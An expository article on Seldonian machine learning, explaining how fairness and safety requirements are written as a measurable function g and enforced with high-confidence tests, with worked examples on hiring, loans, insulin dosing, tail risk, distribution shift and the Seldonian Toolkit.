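# Writing undesirable behaviour as a measurable function, for fairness and for harm

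## Why unwanted behaviour needs a measure of its own

In machine learning, a program learns a rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. Such rules influence who gets a loan or a job, how long people spend in prison and which treatment a patient receives. Some have treated women worse than men, or one ethnic group worse than another, and in medicine or robotics a bad rule can injure people. One response is to define the unwanted behaviour as a mathematical function that assigns a number to each rule the program might learn, and to accept only rules whose number is low enough. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues set out a general framework for doing this in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), and *Science* published a revised version in November 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*.

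### Data, solutions and objectives

A learning algorithm takes training data, D, and returns a solution, θ, such as a line through a cloud of points, a classifier that sorts tumours into benign and malignant, or a policy that picks a dose of insulin before each meal. Someone must first choose the feasible set, Θ, which contains every solution the algorithm may return, and the objective function, f, which gives each solution a score. The algorithm looks for the solution with the highest score. When the task is to predict one number from another, Θ might hold all straight lines, and f might be the negative of the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and truth. That average covers everyone the line might be applied to, including people who are not in the data, so nobody can compute it, and the algorithm has to use an estimate from the sample.

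The designer of an algorithm is typically a machine learning researcher. The user applies it to a problem. Thomas and colleagues give the examples of a child with a LEGO robotics kit, a businessperson fitting a line in Excel and a scientist analysing measurements. Neither term covers the people whom the finished system judges or treats. Users know their own field but often know little statistics. *AI Safety*, UMass Amherst's plain-language account of the work, argues that when a system misbehaves, one should ask how its designers could have let the user prevent it, rather than what the user did wrong.

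### Why accuracy does not bring fairness with it

An algorithm can discriminate without being instructed to. Thomas and colleagues show why by comparing two solutions, of which only the first behaves badly. If both score equally well on f, nothing in the procedure favours the second. If the bad behaviour goes together with a higher score, the algorithm will often return the first. In a simulated hiring problem, they ruled out the common explanations (unbalanced groups, skewed records, too little data, the wrong type of model). The fitted line still favoured one group, because minimising squared error conflicted with keeping average errors equal between groups.

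The team got a similar result with real records. They used three standard algorithms to predict 43,303 Brazilian students' grade point averages over the first three semesters of university from their entrance-exam scores. All three tended to predict too high for men and too low for women. According to UMass Amherst, the difference in average error was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale.

Models with nearly equal accuracy are common, and they can differ greatly in fairness. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) studied the set of all models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best attainable. They compared random members of that set with the fairest member, mainly by the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. On two standard datasets, one about German credit applicants and one about health, some model removed the difference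 entirely while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On a third, doing so lowered accuracy by slightly over two points. Models drawn at random had far larger differences between the groups. However, the paper counts every possible assignment of yes and no to the people in the data as a model, and ordinary training might never produce some of those in the set.

Models trained in practice can also have similar accuracy but very different error gaps between groups. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built possible replacements for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend after release. Two of their methods did almost equally well on people released in 2019, with balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on reoffenders and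 on everyone else) of 70.0 and 70.7 per cent. But the largest gap between groups in the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom a model wrongly flags, averaged 2.5 points for the first method and 11.4 for the second, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed. When Singh and Castillo searched for small gaps among models within one per cent of the best training score, the largest gap in false positive or false negative rates was about 5 points on the 2019 releases. A disparity in one sample can be a poor guide to the next, however, since the method with the 2.5-point gap had shown a 30-point gap on its own training data.

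Users also can't assume that a bias will keep the same direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of fourteen large language models as hiring screeners. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. On race, an earlier bias towards white candidates gave way to either no gap or a bias of up to three percentage points towards Black candidates. A user who manually corrected for the earlier bias would have increased any bias in the opposite direction.

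### Restricting the feasible set

If the objective does not exclude bad behaviour, a hard constraint can remove unacceptable solutions from the feasible set before the search begins, but somebody must know which solutions those are. Engineers sometimes do. For example, control theorists can build controllers that keep a machine out of states they have marked as unsafe. But if a user wants a robot that runs on a neural network never to injure anyone, each candidate solution is a long list of numerical weights, and the user cannot tell from the weights which networks will cause an injury.

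Fairness raises the same difficulty. A user can describe a set as "all lines whose average error differs between men and women by at most 0.1", but listing its members would require the true distribution of men, women and their abilities, and the user has only a sample from it. Thomas and colleagues also apply this criticism to Thomas's earlier work, a 2013 algorithm that guaranteed it would deploy only policies from a safe set but assumed that someone would supply the set.

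A looser variant, the chance constraint, requires only that a solution behave well with high probability. But most methods that use chance constraints assume the user knows the probability distribution of the situations the system will meet, and users seldom do.

### Adding a penalty

The other common remedy is a soft constraint, or penalty, which changes the objective but not the feasible set. The algorithm maximises its original score minus λ times the amount of bad behaviour, where the user picks the weight λ. The penalty has no effect if λ is too small, and the algorithm loses accuracy unnecessarily if λ is too large.

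The hiring simulation shows how hard it is to choose the weight. Suppose the user will accept a gap of at most 0.1 between the two groups' average errors, on a scale where aptitudes mostly lie between −3 and 3. Thomas and colleagues found that the smallest adequate weight was about 4.9. Half that weight left a gap well above 0.1, and double the weight made the predictions needlessly inaccurate. They could find this weight only by drawing a thousand fresh training sets, which a real user cannot do, and 4.9 has no obvious connection to 0.1. The tolerance, which they write as ε, has the same units as prediction error, so a user can choose it by deciding how large a gap is acceptable.

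When unwanted behaviour must stay within a limit, sometimes no penalty weight gives the best permitted solution. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show this in *Position* with a simple example. The goal is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a tolerance ε, which lies between 0 and 1. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best permitted choice is the point where sin x = ε. If a penalty replaces the condition, the goal becomes to minimise cos x + c·sin x for some fixed weight c. This curve is concave across the interval, so its minimum is always at one end. With c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x = 1 and the condition fails. With c above 1, it is at x = 0, where the condition holds but cos x is as large as it can be. At c = 1 the two ends tie. Therefore no value of c gives the point where sin x = ε.

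The difficulty arises because the problem is not convex, and neural network training rarely is. In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues required a classifier to give a certain class an average predicted probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried twenty fixed penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. Fourteen fell short of the target, and six overshot it, reaching 75 per cent or more. They then used a method that raises the weight during training while the average is below the target and lowers it when the average is above. This method hit the target with fifteen of the twenty step sizes they tried, at 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked.

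Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from the outcomes of its actions, have had the same problem. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that act on what they see in simulated environments, describes a penalty method as highly sensitive to its weight and unable to meet a given safety budget even after extensive manual tuning. On some tasks, though, it happened to earn the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the budget. The algorithm in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusts its penalty weight automatically, up to a cap. With a cap of 2, measured unsafe behaviour was more than eight times the limit in one simulated task and more than thirteen times in another. Raising the cap to 5 reduced the second figure to 0.23 times the limit. *SafeDojo* (2026), on training robots, explains that a fixed penalty sets no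 boundary, so behaviour that exceeds the budget can still be favoured if its reward is high enough.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that a developer can relax a requirement without reporting it by lowering a penalty weight, since the change passes for routine tuning. A stated limit, by contrast, is a claim that someone can check and contest. Ramirez and colleagues do not want constraints everywhere, however. When a quantity is only a preference or has no clear threshold, a constraint may draw a sharper line than the problem warrants. This matters for fairness and harm because people often disagree about whether a threshold exists and where it lies.

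With ordinary constraints, as with penalties, a solution can meet the requirement on the training data and fail it on new cases. Thomas and colleagues stress that, with a small sample, a penalised algorithm can find a solution whose measured bias is zero but whose true bias is large, whatever the penalty's weight. In their simulations of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, a standard algorithm whose objective penalised low blood sugar still often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common.

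### The Seldonian proposal

Thomas and colleagues divide the work differently between the user and the algorithm's designer. The user supplies a function g that gives each solution a number, above zero if its behaviour is undesirable and zero or below if it is acceptable. The designer has to build an algorithm that accepts many different choices of g. Whichever one the user picks, the probability that the algorithm returns a solution with g above zero must not exceed a small limit, which the user also sets. The designer therefore searches among algorithms, whereas the standard approach searches only among solutions. Accuracy still matters, but a more accurate solution is not exempt from the requirement. If the algorithm cannot find a solution that it can show to be acceptable with the required confidence, it has to return "No Solution Found".

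This is practical because the user does not need to know the value of g for any particular solution. A medical researcher can recognise a dangerous low in a trace of blood sugar readings without knowing which insulin pump settings would produce one. The algorithm must work that out from the data.

The researchers call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. In UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas explains that Asimov's robots become paralysed because their laws demand certainty that no human will come to harm, and that Seldon's remedy is to reason about safety in probabilities. Thomas also cites a paper that lists 21 definitions of fairness in machine learning as a reason to let users choose which definition to use. The team presents the framework as its contribution and its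 own algorithms as proof of principle, and hopes to open up applications that people had thought too risky for machine learning.

The premise, as stated in Stanford News' *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors*, is that if people can define unsafe or unfair outcomes mathematically, it should be possible to create algorithms that learn from data to avoid them with high confidence. The framework addresses the second part, creating the algorithms. When Thomas and colleagues speak of shifting the burden from the user to the designer, they mean the burden of enforcement; the user no longer has to find λ, but still has to find g. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which presents a related method, points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solutions it returns but cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained, which is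 where many users now start.

Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not give machines a sense of morality or human-like values, and that it does not prevent undesirable behaviour the user never considered. It is meant for users who know what behaviour they want to forbid but have lacked an effective way to forbid it.

A user may also have thought about the behaviour but written a function that measures something else. An admissions office might require equal average errors for men and women when it actually objects to unequal average predictions. UMass Amherst mentions both requirements as things a user could want, but if men's and women's actual grades differ on average, a predictor that satisfies one will fail the other. A Seldonian algorithm would still enforce the office's g with the confidence the office asked for, even though g measures the wrong behaviour.

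## The measure g and what a guarantee about it says

In the Seldonian framework, the measure of undesirable behaviour is a function from solutions to real numbers, g: Θ → ℝ. Users normally build their tolerance into it, so that zero marks the limit of what they accept. Suppose a lender's model predicts who will fail to repay a loan, and a false positive is someone whom the model wrongly expects to default. A lender who accepts a difference of at most ε between the false positive rates of groups A and B can write

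g(θ) = |false positive rate for A − false positive rate for B| − ε.

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, which introduces a software library for building such algorithms, gives the example of a new treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Here g(θ) can be a patient's probability of surviving under the current treatment minus the probability under the new treatment, θ. It is above zero exactly when the new treatment lowers the patient's chance of survival.

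### The designer's optimisation problem

Thomas and colleagues state the designer's task as a search over algorithms:

maximise f(a) over all a in A, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

Here A is the set of algorithms the designer considers, and f scores a whole algorithm, for instance by the average accuracy of its solutions over the training sets it might receive. The user imposes n behavioural constraints, each with its own measure gᵢ and failure probability δᵢ. The designer must satisfy these constraints but need only try to do well on f, because finding the best algorithm is generally intractable.

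The guarantee holds for each constraint separately, so two constraints with δ = 0.05 each leave up to a 10 per cent chance that the returned solution breaks at least one. A user who needs both to hold at once can combine them, for example by using the larger of the two measures as a single g.

The training data D, which include any random numbers the algorithm uses, are the only source of randomness. The probability in the constraint therefore describes the algorithm's results across training sets. If we ran the algorithm on many complete training sets from the same source, at most about 100δ per cent of the solutions would have g above zero. A particular solution θ either has g(θ) ≤ 0 or does not, so the probability that it is acceptable is 0 or 1, but we don't know which.

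Thomas and colleagues apply the behavioural constraint to the solution the algorithm returns, because a simpler-looking formulation they considered gives a weaker guarantee. In that formulation, the algorithm may return any solution that the data support with confidence 1 − δ. Each solution has its own chance of looking better than it is, so the probability of returning an unacceptable one can be as high as min{1, δ|Θ|}, where |Θ| is the number of solutions in Θ. With δ = 0.05, this limit reaches 1 at twenty solutions.

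A measure can also contain its own probability, which is easy to confuse with δ. For a tumour classifier, a user might define g so that g(θ) ≤ 0 exactly when the probability of calling a malignant tumour benign is at most 0.1 per cent. This limit applies across patients, while δ limits the probability, across training sets, that the algorithm returns a classifier that exceeds it. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may return such a classifier on up to one training set in twenty, and the constraint does not limit how many more tumours the classifier misses than the user allowed.

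### Sample statistics and tolerances

Because g describes a whole population, nobody can compute it from a sample. The user can instead supply a sample statistic ĝ, which is computed from data and has an expected value of g. In the hiring simulation, the algorithm pairs an applicant from group A with one from group B and subtracts one prediction error from the other. Over many pairs, the average difference approaches the true gap between the groups. The user wants that gap to lie between −ε and ε, so the algorithm checks each bound separately and allows each check a failure probability of δ/2.

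The tolerance ε has the same units as the quantity the user is measuring. A penalty weight λ instead sets how much extra squared error the user would accept to remove one unit of bias. A sensible choice of λ depends on how large the squared error is, which the user can learn only by analysing the data.

Tolerances also have a drawback. With plenty of data, the algorithm tends to return a solution whose gap is just under ε, because the objective doesn't reward a smaller gap. Thomas and colleagues therefore built a version that adds a penalty on bias to the objective and keeps the constraint. A badly chosen penalty weight can reduce accuracy unnecessarily or leave some avoidable bias, but the constraint still keeps the bias within ε with high probability.

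### From data to a model, or to no model

The Seldonian regression algorithm first splits the data into D₁, with 20 per cent of the cases, and D₂, with the rest. Using D₁, it selects the one candidate solution with the lowest estimated error among those it predicts will pass a later test on D₂. It calculates this prediction from the test's formula and the number of cases in D₂. The prediction is deliberately conservative, because a candidate that only just looks acceptable on D₁ would often fail on D₂. One version doubles the margin of error at this stage.

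The algorithm then runs a safety test, using D₂ to compute an upper bound on g for the candidate. The method it uses gives too low a bound with probability at most δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found (NSF).

The split matters because a candidate chosen for looking fair on some data will tend to look fairer on those data than on new cases. The guarantee comes entirely from the safety test, so a poor method of choosing candidates will produce NSF more often but cannot raise the failure probability above δ.

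Suppose a bad outcome may occur in at most 10 per cent of cases, so that g(θ) = Pr(bad outcome) − 0.10, and the user sets δ = 0.05. On the held-out data, the candidate produces bad outcomes in 6 per cent of cases. Hoeffding's inequality applies to m independent measurements that lie within a range of width b. With probability at least 1 − δ, their true mean is no higher than

sample mean + b√(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

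Each outcome counts as 0 or 1, so b = 1. With 1,000 held-out cases, the added margin is √(2.996/2000), or about 0.039. The upper bound on the rate of bad outcomes is about 9.9 per cent, so the algorithm returns the candidate. With 500 cases, the margin is about 0.055 and the bound about 11.5 per cent, so the algorithm returns NSF, even though the candidate and the observed rate are the same.

The margin shrinks only with the square root of m, so certifying candidates near the limit takes many more held-out cases. At an observed rate of 6 per cent, about 940 cases are enough, but at 8 per cent the user needs about 3,750. Increasing the confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 has a smaller effect, raising the 940 cases to about 1,440.

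### Exact and approximate guarantees

Hoeffding's inequality assumes nothing about the distribution except its range, so its margin is wide. For yes-or-no outcomes, designers can compute the Clopper–Pearson bound directly from the binomial distribution. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that this bound is about twice as tight as Hoeffding's when the observed risk is small. For 30 bad outcomes in 500 cases, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is about 8 per cent, so the candidate that failed above would pass. The designer must choose the method before seeing the results, because trying several and keeping the lowest bound would invalidate the guarantee.

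Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on assumptions that are reasonable but false. The usual one is that the average of many measurements follows a normal distribution. Student's t-test assumes this and estimates the spread of the measurements from the data, which gives a bound of about 7.8 per cent in the 500-case example. They defend such methods by arguing that scientists use them routinely, including in high-risk medical research, and that strict bounds can require impractical amounts of data. They ask designers to state their assumptions. They also reject calling a t-test algorithm Seldonian on the condition that the data are normal, because real data are only approximately normal.

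The approximation worked well in their experiments. They trained classifiers to predict whether the Brazilian students' grade averages would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness in turn, with δ = 0.05 and 250 trials. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each produced unfair classifiers under at least one definition.

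The t-test is less reliable when harms are rare. Suppose a robot injures someone in 1 per cent of its runs, the user tolerates 0.5 per cent, and the held-out data contain 50 runs. The data have a 60 per cent chance of including no injuries. The measured spread is then zero, so the t-test adds no margin and the robot passes. The failure probability is therefore at least 60 per cent, although the user asked for 5 per cent. The Clopper–Pearson bound for no injuries in 50 runs is about 5.8 per cent, far above the tolerance, so an algorithm using it would return NSF (No Solution Found).

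### When returning nothing is acceptable

NSF must satisfy every constraint to be a permitted answer, so Thomas and colleagues require g(NSF) ≤ 0, and later papers set g(NSF) = 0. Under this convention, even an algorithm that always returns NSF is Seldonian, though the objective f should give it a low score. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), which constrains the later effects of a classifier's predictions, also requires its algorithm to be consistent, meaning that if a fair model other than NSF exists, the probability of returning such a model must approach one as the data grow.

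Returning nothing is reasonable when a working system is already in place. In the diabetes simulations, NSF meant keeping the patient's initial insulin settings. The algorithm changed them only when the data gave enough confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. In 200 trials, none of its changes made low blood sugar more common. It could improve on the initial settings with one to five months of data.

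Some applications have no such fallback. If someone must decide today and no earlier system exists, NSF leaves them without a model to use, and Thomas and colleagues accept that their formulation may not be viable there. The Seldonian Toolkit also does not tell the user why it returned NSF. The user may have too few data, or may have imposed constraints that no model can meet together, such as certain combinations of fairness definitions. When data are short, Thomas and colleagues argue against dropping the constraint and using an ordinary algorithm. They suggest weaker guarantees instead, such as requiring that no third party could use the same data to show, with high confidence, that the model is unfair.

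Because NSF counts as acceptable, δ limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable model as a share of all training sets, including those on which it returns nothing, rather than as a share of the models it returns. If δ is 0.05 and every model in Θ is slightly too harmful, the algorithm will return a model on at most 5 per cent of training sets, but every model it returns will be unacceptable. Someone who sees only the deployed models therefore cannot conclude that 95 per cent of them are safe. This is a greater concern when the algorithm rarely returns a model than when it usually does.

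According to *Conformal Policy Control*, conformal methods keep the expected loss below a chosen level α, whereas a Seldonian guarantee holds with high probability for the solution that the algorithm returns. Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose the limit is a 10 per cent rate of bad outcomes. A method whose models have a 55 per cent rate on a tenth of training sets and 5 per cent on the rest averages 10 per cent, but exceeds the limit a tenth of the time. A method that stays at 10 per cent on 95 per cent of training sets and fails completely on the others satisfies the Seldonian guarantee with δ = 0.05, but averages 14.5 per cent. The Seldonian guarantee suits a user who will train one model and keep using it, though even a small δ may be too large if a single complete failure would be intolerable.

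### Averages and rare severe cases

In most of these examples g is built from averages, and an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose the harm to each patient is scored from 0 to 1,000. One policy causes a harm of 1 to every patient. Another causes a harm of 1,000 to one patient in a thousand and none to the rest. Both policies have an average harm of 1, so a constraint on average harm can't distinguish between them.

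Users can instead write a g that limits the probability of a severe event, as in the tumour example, or one that gives severe events extra weight in the average. Thomas and colleagues did the latter for diabetes, using a measure of low blood sugar with particularly large penalties for dangerous lows. Even in a heavily weighted average, though, many small improvements can still offset one catastrophe, and the user has to choose the weights.

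A constraint on the tail of the distribution looks only at the worst cases. The standard measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average harm among the worst fraction β of cases. With β = 1 per cent, the policy that harms everybody slightly scores 1 and the policy with the rare disaster scores 100. A user who sets g(θ) = CVaR(θ) − 10 would therefore accept only the policy that spreads the harm. Formally, if VaR_γ is the level of harm that a fraction γ of cases exceed, then

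CVaR = (1/β) ∫₀^β VaR_γ dγ.

Even specialists can get the direction of the tail wrong. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects this formula in a paper Thomas had written with Learned-Miller the year before. The printed version combined a definition based on the upper tail with an integral meant for the lower one, so read literally, it averaged the least harmful cases. The error did not affect the paper's later results, but a user who enforced such a formula as g would have protected the wrong people.

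Tail constraints need far more data. For losses between 0 and 1, *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* gives a bound with a margin of √(ln(K/δ) / 2nβ²), where n is the number of cases and K is the number of settings the designer tests. With K = 1, this is Hoeffding's margin divided by β. If β is one tenth, the margin is ten times as wide, and a user needs a hundred times as many cases to match Hoeffding's margin, so the worked example would need 100,000 cases instead of 1,000.

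A tail measure also does not help when the data record only whether harm occurred. If 6 per cent of outcomes are harmful, the worst tenth contains all of them, so the average over that tenth is 60 per cent. Limiting that average is the same as limiting the overall rate of harm. The measure becomes useful only when outcomes are graded by severity, which is another judgement the user has to make.

Researchers have since looked for better bounds. *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures* (2023) considers all the distributions close enough to the observed data to be plausible, and takes the worst value of the risk measure among them. The method covers CVaR and several other ways of weighing bad outcomes, if the outcomes have known limits. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) bounds the tail risk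 of one quantity using the tail risk of another whose distribution differs by a limited amount. That could help when the first quantity is hard to sample. With either method, a small sample may still contain no example of the disaster the user fears most.

### Data that change after training

The expected values in g are taken over the population that produced the training data. If the model is later used on a different population, g can be above zero there even though the safety test worked as intended. The Seldonian Toolkit developers give the example of a model that is fair in Los Angeles and unfair in New York, and warn that the toolkit's guarantees no longer hold when the training data and the population the model is used on have different distributions. They also note that an adversary who corrupts even a few training records can make a Seldonian algorithm extremely unsafe.

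*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extends the guarantee to cases where the proportions of some demographic attribute, such as race or sex, differ between training and deployment. It assumes that everything else within each group stays the same. Suppose a model makes errors for 5 per cent of group A and 15 per cent of group B, and the user's limit is 10 per cent overall. If the training population is 80 per cent A, the overall rate is 7 per cent, which is within the limit. If the deployment population is only 40 per cent A, the rate rises to 11 per cent and the model is no longer acceptable.

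When the user knows the new proportions, the algorithm can correct for them with the old data. It multiplies each measurement by the group's new share divided by its old share, calculating both shares using only the cases that g concerns. In the example, this gives each person in A a weight of 1/2 and each person in B a weight of 3. The weighted average then has the right expected value for the new population, and the safety test can proceed as before, but the heavy weights on a small group usually widen the margin.

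More often, the user knows only a range for each group's share. Giguere and colleagues let the user specify these ranges, and the algorithm returns a model only if the upper bound stays below the limit for every combination of shares within them. Wider ranges extend the guarantee to more possible shares but make NSF more likely.

Giguere and colleagues tested their method, Shifty, on the Brazilian student records and on census records of 48,842 people. In the census test, the models predicted who earned over $50,000, the fairness constraints concerned race, and the proportions of men and women changed after training. Models from earlier algorithms, including Seldonian ones, sometimes broke their constraints after the change, but Shifty's did not. Giguere and colleagues also reported no loss of accuracy given enough data. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under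 Demographic Shift*, repeated the experiments with the original code. Their results supported the fairness guarantee, but they could not confirm that it involved no loss of accuracy.

Shifty's guarantee still depends on the user's description of the change. It may fail if the true proportions fall outside the stated intervals, or if people within a group also change. The version that Giguere and colleagues tested also uses the t-test, so its guarantee is approximate even when the description is right.

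Other work assumes a limit on how much the data will change, instead of assuming they won't change at all. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) bounds how much a fairness violation can grow when the distribution shifts by a limited amount, whatever the cause. Its example is an income classifier trained on data from US states in 2014 and reused on data from 2018, where accuracy can fall while the gap between groups widens. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines a predictor as fair if its predictions change little when the mix of protected groups changes. Its guarantees hold across a range of mixes, so nobody needs to know in advance which mix the model will be used on. Both approaches still require someone to judge whether the assumed limit is realistic.

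### Repeated runs

The guarantee covers only a single run, but a user who gets NSF may want to adjust a setting and try again. If each run has a failure probability of δ, the probability of at least one unacceptable solution over k runs can reach min{1, kδ}. With δ = 0.05 and ten runs, that is 50 per cent. Using fresh, independent data for each run would lower it only to 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, or about 40 per cent.

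The toolkit's developers compare this to a drug trial in which the researchers keep testing new symptoms until one of them differs between the groups. Even a drug with no effect will eventually seem to affect something, such as the number of car accidents. Similarly, a user who keeps submitting candidates to the same held-out data will eventually find one that passes by luck. The final output doesn't show how many attempts came before it, so an outsider who wants to rely on the guarantee needs a record of them.

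If the user knows the number of candidates in advance, they can simply split the allowed failure probability, δ, equally among them. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, such as warehouse robots that have to avoid crashing into machines they do not control. The algorithm tests ℓ candidate policies, allows each a failure probability of δ/ℓ, and returns the best performer among those that pass. The guarantee then holds for all the candidates at once. In the worked example, testing ten candidates would raise the required number of held-out cases only from about 940 to about 1,660.

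Correcting for repetition is harder when data keep arriving and nobody knows how many times the algorithm will run. Thomas and colleagues suggest using confidence sequences, bounds that stay valid however often someone checks them, but leave the design of such an algorithm to future work. It might keep the total failure probability at δ over an unlimited number of runs. The toolkit's developers describe all existing Seldonian algorithms as batch methods, which train once on a fixed set of data.

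## Ways for a user to state the measure

A Seldonian guarantee applies to whatever g the user supplies, so the user needs a practical way to supply one. They can write a formula for a sample statistic, type an equation over familiar quantities, label past outcomes, or describe a restriction in ordinary language. The methods later in this list require less mathematics, but they also have limits.

### Writing a sample statistic

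The earliest Seldonian algorithms required ĝ, a sample statistic whose expected value is g. As Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, explains, this restricts users to measures of the form

g(θ) = E[H | C] − ε.

Here H is a number the algorithm can calculate for each case, C is a condition that selects the relevant cases, and ε is the tolerance. Suppose a lender wants to limit false positives among women. H is 1 if the model predicts default and 0 otherwise, and C selects women who repaid. The average of H over those women estimates their false positive rate.

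The user has to know enough statistics to tell whether a formula has the right expected value, and some natural formulas don't. Suppose a model gives positive predictions to exactly half of all men and half of all women. In samples of 100 men and 100 women, the two observed rates will differ by about 5.6 percentage points on average, although the true gap is zero. No formula can completely remove this bias when the number of yes-or-no records is fixed, because the expected value of any statistic is then a polynomial in the true rates p and q. The gap |p − q| is not a polynomial, because its graph has a corner where p = q.

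For a gap, the user can avoid the problem with the paired, two-sided checks from the hiring simulation, but pairing wastes data. A sample of 900 men and 100 women gives only 100 pairs, which leaves the data from 800 men unused.

Ratios are also awkward. Under the 80 per cent rule in US employment practice, one group's rate of positive decisions should be at least 80 per cent of another's. As a measure, this is

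g(θ) = 0.8 − min{p/q, q/p}.

Giguere uses a ratio of this kind to show that the single-average form is too limiting. A user who is good at algebra could rewrite the rule as two constraints, 0.8q − p ≤ 0 and 0.8p − q ≤ 0, which both have simple sample statistics. But a hiring manager is unlikely to think of this, and more complicated measures are harder to rewrite.

### Typing an equation

Giguere let the user type g as an equation. The designer prepares a list of base variables, such as the false positive rate for women or the mean squared error for men, and builds an estimator for each. The user combines these variables and never has to find an estimator for the whole expression.

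UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial on Seldonian algorithms, gives the example

g(θ) = |MSE_male − MSE_female| − 1,

which accepts a model only if its mean squared errors for men and women differ by at most 1. The program turns the equation into a parse tree, with the two errors and the constant 1 at the bottom, the operations above them and g at the top. It then computes a confidence interval for each error from the held-out data. Suppose these run from 2.0 to 2.6 for men and from 1.7 to 2.3 for women. The program carries them up the tree as follows:

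1. **Subtract the women's error from the men's.** The smallest possible difference is 2.0 − 2.3 = −0.3, and the largest is 2.6 − 1.7 = 0.9.
2. **Take the absolute value.** The range from −0.3 to 0.9 includes zero, so it becomes 0 to 0.9.
3. **Subtract 1.** The range for g is −1 to −0.1.

The upper bound on g is −0.1, so the model passes the safety test. If the women's interval had been 1.5 to 2.1, the upper bound would have been 0.1 and the algorithm would have returned NSF. The midpoints of the two intervals would have differed by 0.5, half of what the user allows, but the data would not have ruled out a gap above 1.

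If the equation contains k base variables, the program allows each interval a failure probability of δ/k. All the intervals then contain their true values with probability at least 1 − δ, and whenever they do, g lies within the calculated range. The method therefore needs an interval for each base variable but no unbiased estimator of g, so it can handle absolute values and ratios. For the 80 per cent rule, suppose the positive rate is between 41 and 45 per cent for men and between 37 and 41 per cent for women. The lowest possible ratio is 0.37/0.45, or about 0.82, so g is at most −0.02 and the model passes. If the interval for a denominator includes zero, the ratio has no finite bound and the model can't pass. This can easily happen when a group is small or positive predictions are rare.

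Giguere tested the bounds on 5,278 people's records, which the news organisation ProPublica had used to investigate COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. He trained one model, typed in five definitions of fairness and drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 people each. He then compared each sample's bound with the true value of g across all 5,278 people. With δ = 0.05, at least 95 per cent of the bounds were above the true value for every definition, as the theory requires.

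This test shows that the bounds are valid for the formulas he typed, but not that the formulas express the intended definitions. The thesis appears to swap two of the formulas. If 1 is a positive prediction, as in its formula for demographic parity, its formula for equal opportunity compares false positive rates and the one for predictive equality compares false negative rates. An algorithm would enforce these formulas as typed, as it would the misprinted CVaR formula.

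The user also has to decide how to combine quantities. Giguere writes equalized odds as the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates, minus 0.1. Two gaps of 0.06 would fail this test, but they would pass if the user wrote the larger gap minus 0.1, which the interface also permits.

The bounds can be much wider than necessary when base variables depend on each other. For example, a model's error rate and accuracy always add up to 1, so if a user types "error rate + accuracy − 1", the true value is always zero. But with intervals of 0.1 to 0.2 for the error rate and 0.8 to 0.9 for accuracy, the program calculates a range from −0.1 to 0.1, because it lets the two vary separately. Two algebraically equivalent equations can therefore give different results in the safety test. Giguere notes that accounting for this dependence would tighten the bounds, but that users will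 often not know how strong it is.

The interface can't handle an average that contains another average. Giguere's example is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A user could rewrite variance as E[X²] − E[X]·E[X], which the interface accepts, though the bound may be loose. The average absolute distance from the mean can't be rewritten this way. Designers can add any quantity to the list of base variables if they have a valid confidence interval for it, and Giguere suggests doing this for entropy and for CVaR, the tail measure described above.

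### The Seldonian Toolkit

Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, in *Seldonian Toolkit*, turned the equation interface into a graphical one that runs in a web browser. The user drags blocks into place instead of typing. Some blocks stand for properties of a model, such as its positive rate (PR) or false positive rate (FPR), and others for mathematical operations or groups of people. The user can also start from one of five ready-made fairness constraints and modify it. Their example of demographic parity is

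abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15 ≤ 0.

The vertical bar means "among", so this limits the difference between men's and women's positive rates to 15 percentage points. The user then chooses a δ for each constraint.

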